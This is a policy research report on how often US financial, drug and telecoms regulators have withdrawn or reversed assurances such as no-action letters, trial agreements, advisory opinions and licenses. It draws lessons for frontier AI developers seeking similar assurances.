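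In four of the 336 entries, covering two decisions, recipients or their clients clearly lost an assurance and got no rule in return. The 2007 Heitman letter, on contract clauses that limit an adviser's liability, could be a fifth. Staff withdrew it in 2019 after the commission took a stricter view of such clauses in contracts with ordinary investors.

### How large the risk was

*Division of Investment Management Staff No-Action and Interpretive Letters* lists about 1,000 items from 1993 to 2025. The SEC (2014) said that staff had issued over 30 letters in 2013, and the page has 34 items for that year, so it seems fairly complete. However, it includes some items that are not assurances, such as replies about shareholder proposals, and omits some letters that staff later withdrew, including the two on proxy advisers.

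About 200 of the 336 withdrawn or narrowed statements also date from 1993 or later, so roughly one in five of the division's letters since then has lost some or all of its effect. This is much higher than the CFPB's 2019 estimate that under 1% of SEC letters had ended this way, but both figures can be right. The CFPB made its estimate before the rules of 2020 to 2022, and only five of the entries on the division's list predate those rules.

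The rate of harmful reversals is far lower, at four entries out of about 1,000, or 0.4%. If each letter stood for 15 years on average, that would be one harmful reversal for every 3,750 years of protection. The true risk is probably higher, because many letters covered a single transaction and needed to last only a few weeks, and because the SEC does not claim that its list is complete. Even a risk ten times higher would be well under 1% a year.

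These figures may still make a single company's position look safer than it is. The 336 entries come from 14 decisions, each of which ended every letter on its subject at once. In three of the 14, staff changed their view without a rule. The low rate is reassuring only if a company's letter covers a quiet technical subject rather than one the agency is about to reconsider.

The count also misses assurances that stop applying without anyone withdrawing them. The SEC Office of Inspector General found that staff regarded the relief as "self-executing", meaning that a company automatically loses its protection if it departs from the conditions. Examiners had found many companies violating conditions in letters and exemptions, but the divisions that issued the relief did not systematically track these violations. Some companies may therefore have been relying on letters that no longer protected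 them. The list would also leave out reversals by Congress, such as the one that took away the savings banks' accounting treatment in *Winstar*.

### Temporary letters at the CFTC

The CFTC wrote many more letters than usual after Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 in response to the financial crisis. The act imposed detailed regulation on swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange payments tied to something like an interest rate. According to Risk.net's *Commissioners attack CFTC's no-action letters*, CFTC commissioner Scott O'Malia counted more than 200 no-action letters or other pieces of guidance on 36 Dodd-Frank rules.

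Current and former commissioners complained that the letters covered up flaws in the rules and shut commissioners out of policymaking. One said that commissioners had seen many of the documents only the night before staff issued them. A CFTC letter does not bind the commissioners, so a company that relies on one depends on them not to override it, and they have less reason to respect a letter they never agreed to.

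The case for the CFTC staff's Dodd-Frank letters is that no agency could have written so many rules so quickly without mistakes, and that firms needed answers before the commission could amend the rules. The CFTC's list of the letters, which runs to November 2017, partly supports this. Staff excused international bodies such as the European Stability Mechanism from having to process swaps through a clearinghouse. They gave foreign dealers more time where American rules overlapped with those of their own countries. They also let firms leave the identities of trading partners in certain countries out of their trade reports.

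But some of the letters support the commissioners' view. The CFTC's rules made it difficult for trading platforms to correct clerical errors that caused a swap to be rejected. Staff dealt with the problem by letter every year from 2013 to 2017, although the commission had four years in which to fix the rule. The relief on hiding identities also began as a temporary measure in June 2013, and staff were still extending it in March 2017.

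Of the 67 entries on the list, 27 are explicitly time-limited or extend earlier relief. This makes the CFTC's record hard to compare with the SEC's, because staff seldom need to withdraw a letter that has an expiry date. An agency could therefore withdraw no letters and still leave companies without protection when those letters expire. The list does not show how often this happened, partly because it still included letters whose stated expiry dates had passed.

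The chains of extensions suggest that staff usually renewed relief that firms still needed, but firms had to wait to find out. In February 2017 staff gave relief from a filing requirement for traders with large positions that expired at 12:01 a.m. on 14 August. They extended the relief on 10 August. If they had refused that day, a firm that had not prepared to comply would have had four days to do so.

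With an expiry date, a company at least knows how long it can plan for. PredictIt's letter had no expiry date, and staff could end it whenever they chose. An expiry date helps less with disclosures, because a company cannot take them back.

### Upstart, an AI lender that gave up its letter

The closest precedent for an AI developer is Upstart, which sells banks a lending platform that uses machine learning to decide who gets a loan and at what price. Such a model creates legal risk because it can unintentionally disadvantage a protected group, such as Black applicants. In September 2017 the CFPB gave Upstart a no-action letter on fair lending, the only letter it issued under its 2016 policy.

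In return, Upstart shared information about its model's results. In 2019 the Bureau reported that, in the company's tests, the model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional one, and approved borrowers' average rates were 16% lower. The Bureau thus learned about a new kind of lending model that it might not otherwise have seen, and Upstart avoided a fair lending case over the model.

In November 2020 the CFPB gave Upstart a second no-action letter, for 36 months. The letter required Upstart to tell the CFPB about significant changes to its model before making them. On 13 April 2022 Upstart told the CFPB that it planned to add a significant number of new variables. The CFPB said it needed enough time to evaluate them rigorously. Upstart instead asked the CFPB to end the letter, which it did in June 2022, about halfway through the term. Upstart could then change its model without waiting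 for approval, but it no longer had protection for new loans.

Upstart's partner banks made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion through its platform in 2021. Eight weeks after Upstart's notice, the Bureau still had not issued a modified letter, although it had expected such requests to take about 30 days.

The Bureau kept its promise, because it did what the letter said and the company chose to leave. The letter required advance notice of model changes, which made it acceptable to the regulator but too slow for a company that kept improving its model. Frontier developers change their models more often and more extensively than Upstart did, so they would probably face the same choice sooner.

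The Bureau's attitude may also have mattered. Two weeks earlier, it had closed the office that ran the no-action program, saying the program had proved ineffective. When it announced the end of Upstart's letter, it called the letter "special regulatory treatment" and put "artificial intelligence" in quotation marks. A company reading those statements would have had little hope of another renewal in 2023, and so less reason to keep its letter for the second half of the term.

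### A policy that changed four times

The Bureau's policy on no-action letters has been less stable than the letters themselves. The Bureau issued the policy in February 2016 and replaced it with a more generous one in September 2019. It rescinded that policy in September 2022 and issued a new one in January 2025 under the same director. In May 2025, under new leadership, it withdrew 67 guidance documents, including the new policy.

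The Bureau's general reason for the May 2025 withdrawals was that it wanted to issue only guidance that was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. This makes sense for documents that add to the burden, but it is an odd reason to withdraw a policy meant to give companies relief.

None of these changes canceled a letter retroactively, and an agency can close a program to new applicants while honoring the assurances it has already given. But closing a program can hurt companies that do not yet have a letter. They cannot recover the cost of applying. They also have to explain their product and legal doubts to the regulator before they get any protection, so they may have told it where they think they are breaking the law and received no letter. A company that began preparing an application when the Bureau reissued its policy in January 2025 had about four months to get an answer.

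## How often have drug regulators gone back on assurances?

A drug company depends on its regulator more than a fund manager does, because it cannot sell a new drug until the FDA accepts its evidence. Companies therefore ask in advance what evidence will be enough, then spend years on trials designed around the answer. The answer may come in published guidance, a meeting or a written agreement about one trial. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, also gives companies binding opinions on whether a payment or discount might count as a kickback.

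Officials have very rarely gone back on the written agreements and the kickback opinions, which rest on statutes. Guidance and meeting advice, which most companies rely on, have proved less dependable.

### Guidance and policies of not enforcing

The FDA's non-binding guidance gave the e-cigarette makers in *Wages and White Lion* little help in court. Even so, industries have grown up relying on the FDA's stated or unstated decisions not to enforce a law.

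One example is homeopathic products, which federal law treats as drugs, though the FDA has never approved one as safe and effective. In 1988 the FDA published a policy setting out when companies could sell them anyway. Decades later it received reports of seizures in babies who had taken homeopathic teething tablets, some of which contained inconsistent amounts of belladonna, a poisonous plant. In 2017 the FDA proposed to concentrate on the riskiest products, and in October 2019 it withdrew the 1988 policy. Most homeopathic products stayed on sale, but the change hurt companies like MediNatura, which imported homeopathic injections until the FDA blocked them. In 2021 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to order the FDA to restore the policy while MediNatura's lawsuit continued.

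Policy on laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs and runs, has been less stable. The FDA maintained for decades that a 1976 law on medical devices gave it authority over these tests, but it generally did not regulate them. It proposed to start doing so in 2014 and shelved the plan after the 2016 election. In August 2020 HHS announced that laboratories would not need FDA review for such tests unless the agency first wrote a formal rule. A new administration withdrew that policy in November 2021. In May 2024 the FDA adopted a rule that would end its leniency over four years, though it planned to spare tests already on the market from most of the requirements.

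Laboratory groups sued, and on 31 March 2025, five weeks before the first stage was due to begin, a federal judge in Texas struck down the rule. The FDA did not appeal, and in September 2025 it restored the old wording of its regulations. The laboratories are now better protected than they were under the FDA's forbearance. They won because the judge held that the tests are professional services, not devices, and so outside the FDA's authority, rather than because they had relied on the forbearance. An industry whose products clearly fall under the statute could not argue that the regulator lacked authority.

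Companies can also face unexpected costs when an agency keeps its promise. In March 2020 the FDA let distilleries make hand sanitizer without meeting the usual rules for drug makers. In October 2021 it announced that the policy would end on 31 December and gave companies until March 2022 to sell their remaining stock. But in the last days of 2020, while the policy was still in force, the distilleries learned that they each owed a $14,060 fee because they had registered as drug makers. The fee came from a separate law that Congress had passed that spring. HHS canceled the fees within days, after an outcry. Nobody had promised the distilleries that they would owe nothing for making sanitizer, although many had probably assumed it.

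These cases suggest that a long-standing policy can end when products start to cause visible harm or when the department's leadership changes. We can't calculate a reversal rate from them, because the FDA also declines to enforce in many situations without saying so publicly.

### Advice given in meetings

Before a company starts the large trials meant to prove that a drug works, it usually meets the FDA's reviewers, who keep minutes. Under FDA regulations, reviewers are supposed to presume that a trial run as agreed at this meeting has an adequate design, unless a significant scientific development requires otherwise. This presumption is firmer than guidance, but it does not apply to the great deal of advice companies get in other meetings and letters.

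In 2025 and 2026 several companies complained that the FDA had gone back on such advice. One was uniQure, which was developing a gene therapy for Huntington's disease that surgeons deliver into the brain. In December 2024 the company said the FDA had agreed that comparing a small group of treated patients with records of untreated patients from outside its trial could support an early form of approval. In September 2025 it reported that the higher dose had slowed the disease by 75% over three years. In November it said the FDA no longer accepted the comparison as the main evidence, and uniQure's share price fell by about half. In early 2026 FDA officials said the agency had never agreed to accept the comparison, and they wanted a randomized trial in which some patients would have sham surgery.

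Outsiders could check some of the FDA's advice in its dispute with Moderna. In February 2026 the FDA refused to review the company's application for a flu vaccine, which rested on a trial of about 40,000 adults aged 50 and over. The FDA objected that the comparison group had received a standard-dose vaccine rather than one of the stronger vaccines that health officials recommend for people over 65. Moderna said that the FDA had called the standard dose acceptable in 2024. HHS replied that Moderna had ignored the FDA's clear advice to use a stronger vaccine for older participants. In 2024 the FDA had recommended the stronger vaccine but accepted the standard dose. Moderna has the stronger case, since an agency that calls a design acceptable should at least review the results. About a week later the FDA agreed to review the application, after Moderna proposed a different type of approval for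 older people and promised a further study.

The FDA normally keeps meeting minutes confidential, so outsiders usually hear only the company's side and have reason to be cautious about claims that the agency reversed its advice. In 2015 Peter Lurie and colleagues, who had worked at the FDA, compared 61 of the agency's rejection letters with what the companies had announced. The announcements covered only about 14% of the points in the letters, and some companies announced nothing. The study did not examine reversed advice, but a company that leaves out most of the FDA's objections may also leave out the caveats in its earlier advice. The FDA began publishing its rejection letters in bulk in July 2025, which should make such disputes easier to judge.

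### How a special protocol assessment works

A company that wants more than meeting minutes can ask for a special protocol assessment, a review that can end in a written agreement on the design of one trial. Under the FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018), the company normally meets the reviewers first, then must submit its plan with specific questions before the trial begins. The FDA aims to answer 90% of requests within 45 days. Reviewers look at which patients the trial will admit, what dose they will get, what outcome the researchers will measure and how they will analyze it, because these features determine whether the trial can prove anything. The FDA then either sends a letter of agreement or explains why it doesn't agree, in which case the company can revise the plan or run the trial without an agreement.

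Congress created this procedure in 1997. Once the trial has begun, the terms can change only if the company consents in writing, or if the head of the reviewing division finds that a "substantial scientific issue" has come to light since testing started, and that the FDA cannot judge whether the drug is safe or works without settling it. In the second case, the division head must tell the company, offer it a meeting and set out the evidence in writing. The company can then appeal within the agency.

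The second exception, for a substantial scientific issue, covers both new data and a "reevaluation or improved understanding" of what scientists already knew. BIO (2016), the biotechnology trade association, told the FDA that companies needed a fuller account of what counts as such an issue before they could judge the value of an agreement. The final guidance gives four examples, though the FDA notes there may be others: doubts about whether the agreed outcome matters to patients, new safety concerns, a major shift in how doctors diagnose or treat the disease, and false or incomplete information from the company.

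A company can run the trial exactly as agreed, reach the agreed target and still not win approval, because the FDA judges the application as a whole. If the company departs substantially from the plan, the FDA is no longer bound by the agreement.

Between 1997 and 2016 the FDA's drug center made more than 1,000 of these agreements and rescinded fewer than 1% of them, perhaps ten at most. This is a good record, but the risk was higher for a company with a successful trial, because the FDA has little reason to rescind an agreement about a trial that failed or never started. The total may also include agreements on animal cancer studies and shelf-life tests, which are eligible for the same procedure. If only half of the 1,000 led to a successful trial, the risk for those companies could have been close to 2%.

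### Amarin and the ANCHOR trial

Amarin was one of the few companies to lose an agreement. It makes Vascepa, a purified fish-oil drug that lowers triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. The FDA approved Vascepa only for people with very high levels, above 500 milligrams per deciliter, but Amarin also wanted to sell it to the much larger group of statin users with levels between 200 and 500. The FDA agreed to the design of a trial called ANCHOR, which would succeed if the drug lowered triglycerides enough. About 700 patients took part, and Amarin reported success in 2011.

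Amarin relied on the agreement for more than ANCHOR. The FDA had also wanted Amarin to have a much larger trial, which would count heart attacks and strokes, well under way before it applied for the wider use. Amarin started that trial, REDUCE-IT, which eventually enrolled more than 8,000 people.

On 16 October 2013 a panel of outside experts advised the FDA against the wider use until Amarin had results from a trial of this kind, according to NEJM's *FDA Advisory Panel* (2013). Within two weeks the FDA rescinded the ANCHOR agreement. BioCentury's *FDA says Amarin's ANCHOR endpoint no longer sufficient* (2013) reported that the agency no longer thought a fall in triglycerides was enough to show that a drug reduced cardiovascular risk in these patients. Since the agreement, large trials had found that adding fenofibrate or niacin, which also lower triglycerides, to statins did not significantly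 reduce heart attacks and strokes.

FDAnews' *FDA Pulls Amarin’s SPA for Vascepa Trial, Casting Further Doubt on sNDA* (2013) described the rescission as Amarin's third setback in two weeks. The company had already cut staff to stay in business after the panel's vote. Citeline's *RESCINDED* reported that its shares fell 16% in after-hours trading on the news. They fell another 24% in January 2014, when the FDA refused to reinstate the agreement, according to BioCentury's *FDA declines to reinstate Vascepa SPA* (2014). Amarin argued that the panel would have backed the drug if the FDA had asked it about the use the agreement covered. Amarin (2014) said the FDA accepted that its evidence justified testing whether Vascepa prevented heart attacks, which REDUCE-IT was already doing. Amarin's appeals failed, and in 2015 the FDA turned down the wider use.

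The FDA's reason was sound and fits the statute, but its timing is harder to defend. The last of the disappointing trials had reported by March 2013, and the FDA waited until October to rescind, after the panel had voted. One reason the FDA gives for rescission is to keep people from enrolling in a trial that cannot serve its purpose, but ANCHOR had finished more than two years earlier.

In 2018 Amarin announced that patients taking Vascepa in the REDUCE-IT trial had about 25% fewer heart attacks, strokes and similar events than those on a placebo. Some researchers think the mineral oil in the placebo exaggerated the difference. The FDA approved the drug for a wider group in December 2019, six years after it rescinded the agreement. The drug seems to work, but its benefit did not depend on how far a patient's triglycerides had fallen, so the FDA was right to distrust the measure it had agreed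 to.

The FDA Law Blog post *FDA Revises Guidance on Special Protocol Assessments, Attempts to Reduce Uncertainty* argues that every time the FDA rescinds an agreement, the whole procedure becomes less valuable, especially when the trial is complete or nearly complete. If an agency agreed with a frontier AI developer on which tests would show that a model was safe, it would also need to be able to rescind that agreement. It would probably do so more often than the FDA has, because researchers are still learning what their tests of AI models measure.

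### The inspector general's opinions

The HHS inspector general's advisory opinions are the firmest assurances in American drug regulation. The Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to offer something of value to steer patients toward products that Medicare or another federal program will pay for. The wording is broad enough that it could cover some harmless discounts and charitable gifts, so Congress set up a process in 1996 for ruling on specific arrangements. The requester describes its plan and certifies the facts. A favorable opinion binds HHS but not the Justice Department. According to HHS OIG's *Advisory Opinion FAQs*, only the requester can rely on it.

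The inspector general can terminate or rescind an opinion. Under the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), if he terminates it, he will not take action over the arrangement as long as the requester promptly stops it in good faith. He can rescind it only if the requester did not disclose the important facts fully and accurately, and the opinion is then treated as if it had never existed. Either way, he must first give the requester notice and a chance to respond (eCFR, *Rescission, termination or modification*).

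By 25 November 2026 the inspector general had published 486 opinions, according to HHS OIG's *Browse Advisory Opinions*. Six of 38 recent opinions on the list were unfavorable. If that share is typical, about 400 of the 486 were favorable and so count as assurances. The inspector general appears to have rescinded one of them. Healthcare Law Insights' *OIG Rescinds Favorable Advisory Opinion for Patient Assistance Charity Caring Voice Coalition* (2017) called the rescission unprecedented, and there is no sign of another since. One in 400 is 0.25%, slightly below the rate of harmful reversals among the SEC letters.

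The inspector general had issued the rescinded opinion to Caring Voice Coalition, one of the largest American charities that help patients pay their share of drug costs. Drug companies donated to it, and it helped patients who might be taking those companies' drugs. Such a charity can easily become a way for a company to cover its own customers' costs while Medicare pays the rest of a high price. The inspector general approved the arrangement in 2006 because the charity certified that donors would have no influence over its programs and would receive no data about individual patients.

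In HHS OIG's *Final Notice of Rescission of OIG Advisory Opinion No. 06-04* (2017), the inspector general's chief counsel found that the charity had broken both promises. It had given at least one donor data that would let the donor match its gifts to prescriptions for its own drugs, and it had let donors influence which diseases its funds covered. After receiving a preliminary notice in August 2017, the charity did not dispute the findings, but it offered a new compliance program and warned that it would probably close if it lost the opinion. The inspector general rescinded the opinion in November, retroactive to its date of issue, which left more than eleven years of the charity's conduct without protection.

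Caring Voice then announced that it would give patients no financial help in 2018. Drug companies that stepped in with free drugs might have broken the kickback law, so the inspector general gave another informal assurance. Paster, writing on the legal site JD Supra, quotes his letter of 4 January 2018 to the drug industry's trade association. It promised, on certain conditions, that he would not sanction companies for giving free drugs that year to patients whom Caring Voice had been supporting.

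The 2006 opinion covered only the charity, so the donors never had an assurance of their own. In December 2017 United Therapeutics, which had donated to Caring Voice, agreed to pay $210 million to settle kickback claims. Pfizer later reached a settlement over its own use of a charity. Neither company admitted liability. Pink Sheet's *Copay Charity Assistance Advisory Rescinded Over Patient Steering Concerns* (2017) links to its reports on both settlements.

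Caring Voice lost its protection because it had given the inspector general false assurances, so the precedent poses little risk to an honest requester. The risk is greater for a company whose product changes after it has certified the facts, because the inspector general does not investigate the facts and relies entirely on what the requester tells him. If the company let its description go out of date, it could be accused of not having disclosed everything.

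Honest requesters have more often had to accept tighter conditions. In 2005 the inspector general published general advice on charities like Caring Voice, admitting he could only speculate about the risks. In 2014 he issued stricter advice, explaining in a new HHS OIG bulletin that it was based on what he had learned since, and began to revise the opinions that charities already held. He modified Caring Voice's in December 2015. Seven more opinions on similar programs changed between January 2016 and March 2017, probably for the same reason. As with the SEC's letters, a single change of policy affected every assurance on the subject.

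The HHS general counsel, the department's chief lawyer, also issues advisory opinions, and these have been less reliable. The office has marked a series of them from 2020 and 2021 as the views of a prior administration, according to HHS. It has withdrawn one of those and is reconsidering an opinion from 2024. A company offered an "advisory opinion" by HHS would need to check which office had signed it.

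## How often have telecoms regulators gone back on assurances?

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, telephone and internet companies, often gives assurances through licenses to use radio waves and waivers of its rules. These are firmer than a staff letter or the minutes of a meeting, but investors have still lost billions of dollars after such approvals.

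Nobody seems to have counted how many licenses, waivers and policies the FCC has gone back on. The best-known reversals drew attention because they involved large sums or reached the Supreme Court, so they can show how an FCC assurance fails but not how often.

### LightSquared and the GPS problem

In 2003 the FCC began letting satellite phone companies add cell towers that used the same frequencies as their satellites. It gave this permission to the company later called LightSquared in 2004, and dropped a limit on the number of towers in 2005. According to its *International Bureau Invites Comment on NTIA Letter Regarding LightSquared Conditional Waiver* (2012), the FCC consulted the GPS industry and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that represents federal users of radio frequencies. It adopted their recommendations for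 keeping stray signals out of the GPS frequencies.

Nobody raised a different problem, called overload. LightSquared's frequencies are next to those of GPS, and many GPS receivers also pick up signals from neighboring frequencies. A strong tower nearby can drown out the faint signals from GPS satellites even if the tower transmits only on its own frequencies.

In March 2010 FCC staff let a hedge fund, Harbinger Capital Partners, take control of the company that became LightSquared, on condition that it build a national network. The company committed to cover at least 100 million people by the end of 2012 and 260 million by the end of 2015. GPS manufacturers had raised concerns about interference in 2009 but told the FCC a month later that they had resolved them with the company. They first objected to overload from the network's towers in late 2010, when LightSquared was asking for a waiver.

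The waiver concerned phones, not towers. FCC rules required LightSquared to offer satellite and ground service together, but the company wanted its wholesale customers to be able to sell devices that worked only with the towers. FCC staff granted the waiver on 26 January 2011, but their *Order and Authorization* (2011) barred LightSquared from starting commercial service under it until the FCC, after consulting NTIA, was satisfied that the GPS problem was solved. LightSquared had offered to accept such a condition five days earlier and had said it was confident of avoiding delays.

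After tests, NTIA told the FCC on 14 February 2012 that no available fix would both protect GPS and leave LightSquared with a workable network. The next day the FCC proposed to cancel the waiver and indefinitely suspend the permission for towers that it had first given in 2004. LightSquared filed for bankruptcy three months later.

By the time of the waiver, the company had spent $600 million on a satellite. It had also agreed to pay another operator, Inmarsat, $337.5 million over 15 months so that the two could rearrange their frequencies, and was putting over $50 million into chips for phones. According to Inside GNSS's *Harbinger Sues U.S. Government over LightSquared*, Harbinger later sued the government, claiming it had spent almost $1.9 billion of its own funds. The Center for Public Integrity's *FCC sends wireless broadband firm LightSquared back to square one* put the investment by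 Harbinger's founder, Philip Falcone, at more than $3 billion. Lenders had separately lent $1.5 billion.

### Did the condition fail, or the regulator?

The FCC had said that LightSquared could not launch until it solved the GPS problem. LightSquared did not solve it, so it did not launch. Anyone who invested after January 2011 could read the condition and take the risk into account. In December 2011, Congress also barred the FCC from lifting the condition while the GPS concerns remained.

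Falcone has a better argument about the money he committed earlier. In Next TV's *Falcone on FCC LightSquared Decision*, he said he had invested relying on the FCC's stated conditions for a license. The 2004 and 2010 approvals did not make the launch depend on solving overload, yet the 2012 proposal would have suspended the permission they gave. The FCC acknowledged that the test results concerned the towers, not the phones covered by the waiver.

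The FCC's worst mistake was to approve a national network on frequencies next to GPS, and require the company to build it quickly, before anyone had tested how it would affect GPS receivers. The FCC repeated the mistake in the waiver order by keeping the construction targets, so LightSquared had to keep building a network it was forbidden to switch on. The GPS industry is also partly to blame, because it had taken part in the rulemaking years earlier and its receivers were picking up frequencies that the FCC had assigned to someone else.

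The FCC then took years to decide what LightSquared could do. In February 2012 it proposed to suspend part of the company's license, and LightSquared continued to run its satellite service. An article for the Hoover Institution, by a paid consultant to Harbinger, wrongly claims that the FCC canceled the license that month. In June 2014 the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York noted in its *Post-Trial Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* that the FCC had still taken no definitive action on the company's frequencies. A cancellation would have given LightSquared a final decision to challenge in court.

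The uncertainty also made it hard to rescue the company. The FCC told the bankruptcy court that it could give no assurances about what it would decide or when. Robert McDowell, a former FCC commissioner called by LightSquared's side, predicted that the FCC would approve an important block of frequencies within seven years. The judge gave his opinion little weight, calling it "simply an educated guess", though the FCC did approve the block after six years.

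### The 2020 approval and the $50 billion claim

LightSquared left bankruptcy in December 2015, according to Wiley Rein (2015), a law firm that advised two of its new owners. It then renamed itself Ligado Networks, reached agreements with makers of GPS devices, and gave up its plan to use the frequencies nearest GPS for towers. In April 2020 the FCC approved the new network, although NTIA still objected.

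Ligado's October 2023 *Complaint* says the company relied on this approval to raise about $4 billion and convert $6 billion of debt into shares. The approval required Ligado to work with any federal agency whose GPS devices its towers might affect. In January 2021 Congress added conditions that made the launch depend even more on the Defense Department. Ligado never launched, and in January 2025 it filed for bankruptcy again.

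Ligado alleges that the Defense Department was secretly using its frequencies and exaggerated the danger to GPS to hide this. No court has decided whether that is true. The company first claimed $39 billion (Breaking Defense, *Ligado's $39B lawsuit against federal government can move forward, judge rules*, 2024). By September 2026 it was claiming $50 billion (Neenan, *Ligado Now Claiming $50 Billion in Damages By Defense Department*, 2026).

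Ligado relies on the constitutional rule that the government must pay for private property it takes. Unlike the savings banks in *Winstar*, it has no contract in which the government agreed to bear the cost of a change. A trial judge let most of the case proceed in 2024 but held that Congress could restrict the license without paying, because a license gives its holder no property right against Congress.

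In March 2026 an appeals court also declined to decide whether Ligado had a property right against other agencies. Writing for the court in *Ligado Networks LLC v. United States*, Taranto (2026) explained why the claim is difficult. Radio license holders have no legal right beyond the license's terms, and Ligado's terms made its launch depend on the cooperation of agencies that the FCC apparently had not ordered to cooperate. But he left open whether investors' expectations could count, and told the trial court to look at the details again. In October 2026 the Justice Department asked the trial court to dismiss the case, arguing that a license carries no property rights, according to Neenan (2026) in *DOJ Asks Judge to Toss Ligado Takings Case*.

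The FCC never withdrew the 2020 approval. If Ligado's account is right, the Defense Department, which had never promised the company anything, ruined it anyway. A frontier AI developer with an assurance from a civilian agency would have similar reason to ask whether the Defense Department agreed.

### Swearing on live television

Federal law bans indecent language on broadcast television and radio during the hours when children are likely to be watching or listening. For decades the FCC generally did not act against a single swear word. In 2001 it published guidance saying that repetition was a sign of indecency and that a passing remark counted in the broadcaster's favor.

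In January 2003 the singer Bono swore once on NBC while accepting a Golden Globe award. FCC staff rejected complaints about it that October because the remark was so brief. In March 2004 the commissioners overruled their staff and announced that even one use of the word could be indecent. They did not fine NBC, because it had no notice of the new policy.

The FCC was less careful with other broadcasters. In 2006 it found that Fox had broken the law by airing swear words at two awards shows in 2002 and 2003, before the policy changed. It did not fine Fox for these broadcasts, but it later fined 45 ABC stations $27,500 each, about $1.24 million in all, over a February 2003 episode of the police drama *NYPD Blue* that showed a woman's bare buttocks for about seven seconds.

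In *FCC v. Fox* (2009) the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the FCC had changed its policy lawfully. The Court accepted the FCC's reasons, which were that a single word can harm children and that technology had made it easier to bleep words. It did not require the FCC to prove that the new policy was better than the old one.

When the case returned in 2012, the Court ruled without dissent for Fox and ABC because neither had received fair notice. The government argued that Fox had suffered no harm, since the FCC had not fined it and had promised not to hold the broadcasts against it. The Court replied that the law let the FCC consider past offenses when setting later fines, so its promise was "insufficient to remedy the constitutional violation". The justices had good reason not to trust the promise, because the FCC would have kept the finding and the power to use it. An AI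 developer that reports a flaw faces a similar problem if the agency promises not to use the report but keeps it on file.

Broadcasters also kept some programs off the air. In November 2004, more than 60 ABC stations refused to show the war film *Saving Private Ryan*, which contains a lot of swearing, although ABC had shown it in earlier years. At least one station owner had asked the FCC for an assurance in advance, but the FCC declined to give one. About three months later, it ruled that the film was not indecent.

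### Net neutrality and free data

Net neutrality rules stop internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites, or charging them for faster delivery. The FCC's power to impose such rules has depended mostly on whether it classifies broadband as an "information service", which it can regulate only lightly, or as a "telecommunications service", like a telephone line.

The FCC chose the lighter regulatory category for cable broadband in 2002 and for telephone companies' broadband in 2005. That year it also published four principles on open internet access, which its chairman, Kevin Martin, acknowledged were not enforceable. In 2008, with Martin still in charge, the FCC ruled that Comcast had violated them by slowing customers' file sharing. It imposed no fine, and in 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington threw out the ruling because the FCC lacked the legal authority to make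 it. Comcast's case is the clearest reversal in the net neutrality dispute because the FCC enforced principles that its own chairman had called unenforceable.

The formal rules changed more often:

| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2010 | The FCC adopts rules without changing the classification |
| 2014 | A court strikes down the main rules |
| 2015 | The FCC moves broadband into the stricter category and adopts new rules |
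| 2017 | The FCC votes to undo both steps, with effect from June 2018 |
| 2024 | The FCC votes to restore both, but a court blocks the change |
| 2025 | The court rules that broadband belongs in the lighter category |

The FCC's votes in 2017 and 2024 both followed a change of president. Providers challenged the 2015 change in court, arguing that they had invested in their networks in reliance on the lighter regulatory category. The judges rejected that argument in 2016, accepting the FCC's view that the classification affected investment at most indirectly. The two sides still disagree about how the rules affected investment, so nobody can reliably estimate what these changes cost. The changes applied only to later conduct, and companies usually had months to prepare.

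The 2025 ruling may prove more stable than anything the FCC adopted. In 2024 the Supreme Court told courts to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies, and a federal appeals court in Ohio did so in this case. A new FCC chairman would probably need Congress to change the law to reverse the ruling's effect. The laboratories that defeated the FDA's rule on their tests gained the same kind of security.

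FCC staff can withdraw a document within weeks of publishing it, as they did with a report on free-data plans. Under these plans, a mobile carrier does not count certain services, sometimes its own video service, against a customer's data limit. The 2015 rules did not ban them, and the FCC said it would judge them case by case. On 11 January 2017, nine days before a new president took office, staff published the report, which found that AT&T's and Verizon's plans could harm competition. On 3 February, under a new chairman, staff withdrew it, declared that it had no legal effect, and closed their inquiries into the carriers.

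This reversal helped the carriers and hurt rival video services that might have used the report to press for action. But the FCC's decision did not bind the states. California passed its own net neutrality law in 2018, with limits on free data, and began enforcing it in 2021. AT&T then ended, nationwide, the program that let companies pay to have their data exempted.

### Network security after the Salt Typhoon hacks

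In 2024 US officials found that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group, had broken into several American telephone and internet carriers. In some cases the hackers reached the systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. In January 2025, days before another change of president, the FCC ruled that a 1994 wiretapping law already required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access. It also proposed requiring carriers to certify each year that they had a plan for managing security risks.

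On 20 November 2025 the FCC rescinded the ruling by two votes to one and withdrew the proposal. The majority argued that the earlier commission had misread a law about wiretaps as a general duty to secure networks, and had given carriers no clear standard to meet. It pointed out that, after talks with the agency, carriers had agreed to patch vulnerable equipment faster, tighten access to their systems, and share more information about threats.

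Anna Gomez, the commissioner who voted against the decision, objected that voluntary promises without enforcement would not stop state-backed hackers. Some Democratic senators made similar criticisms, and the critics had the better argument on this point. The FCC's reading of the 1994 law may well have been the more natural one, but that was a reason to write a proper rule rather than rely on promises that carriers could drop without penalty. The FCC had taken a similar approach to net neutrality in 2017, when it cited internet providers' public promises not to block or slow websites. In that case, though, the FTC could sue a provider for deceiving its customers.

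The carriers seem to have won for now, but their position is not very secure. A future commission could adopt the 2025 reading of the law again. Agencies that interpret an old statute generally claim to be explaining what it has always meant, so carriers could then face questions about what they did in the meantime. Fair notice should protect them from fines, and the FCC generally has only a year after a violation to begin a case. Neither would stop customers from suing after a breach and citing the carriers' own promises as evidence that the carriers knew what they should do.

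### What the reversals cost

| Reversal | Main cost | Did the FCC punish past conduct? |
|---|---|---|
| LightSquared, 2012 | Bankruptcy; Harbinger claims almost $1.9 billion | No |
| Ligado, after 2020 | A network that never launched; $4 billion raised and a $50 billion claim | No |
| Swearing and nudity on television | $1.24 million in fines, which the courts set aside, and programs that stations did not show | Yes |
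| Comcast's file-sharing policy, 2008 | An adverse ruling, which a court set aside | Yes, but without a fine |
| Net neutrality rules, 2015 to 2025 | Compliance costs and disputed effects on investment | No |
| Free-data report, 2017 | Little for carriers; rivals lost a finding in their favor | No |
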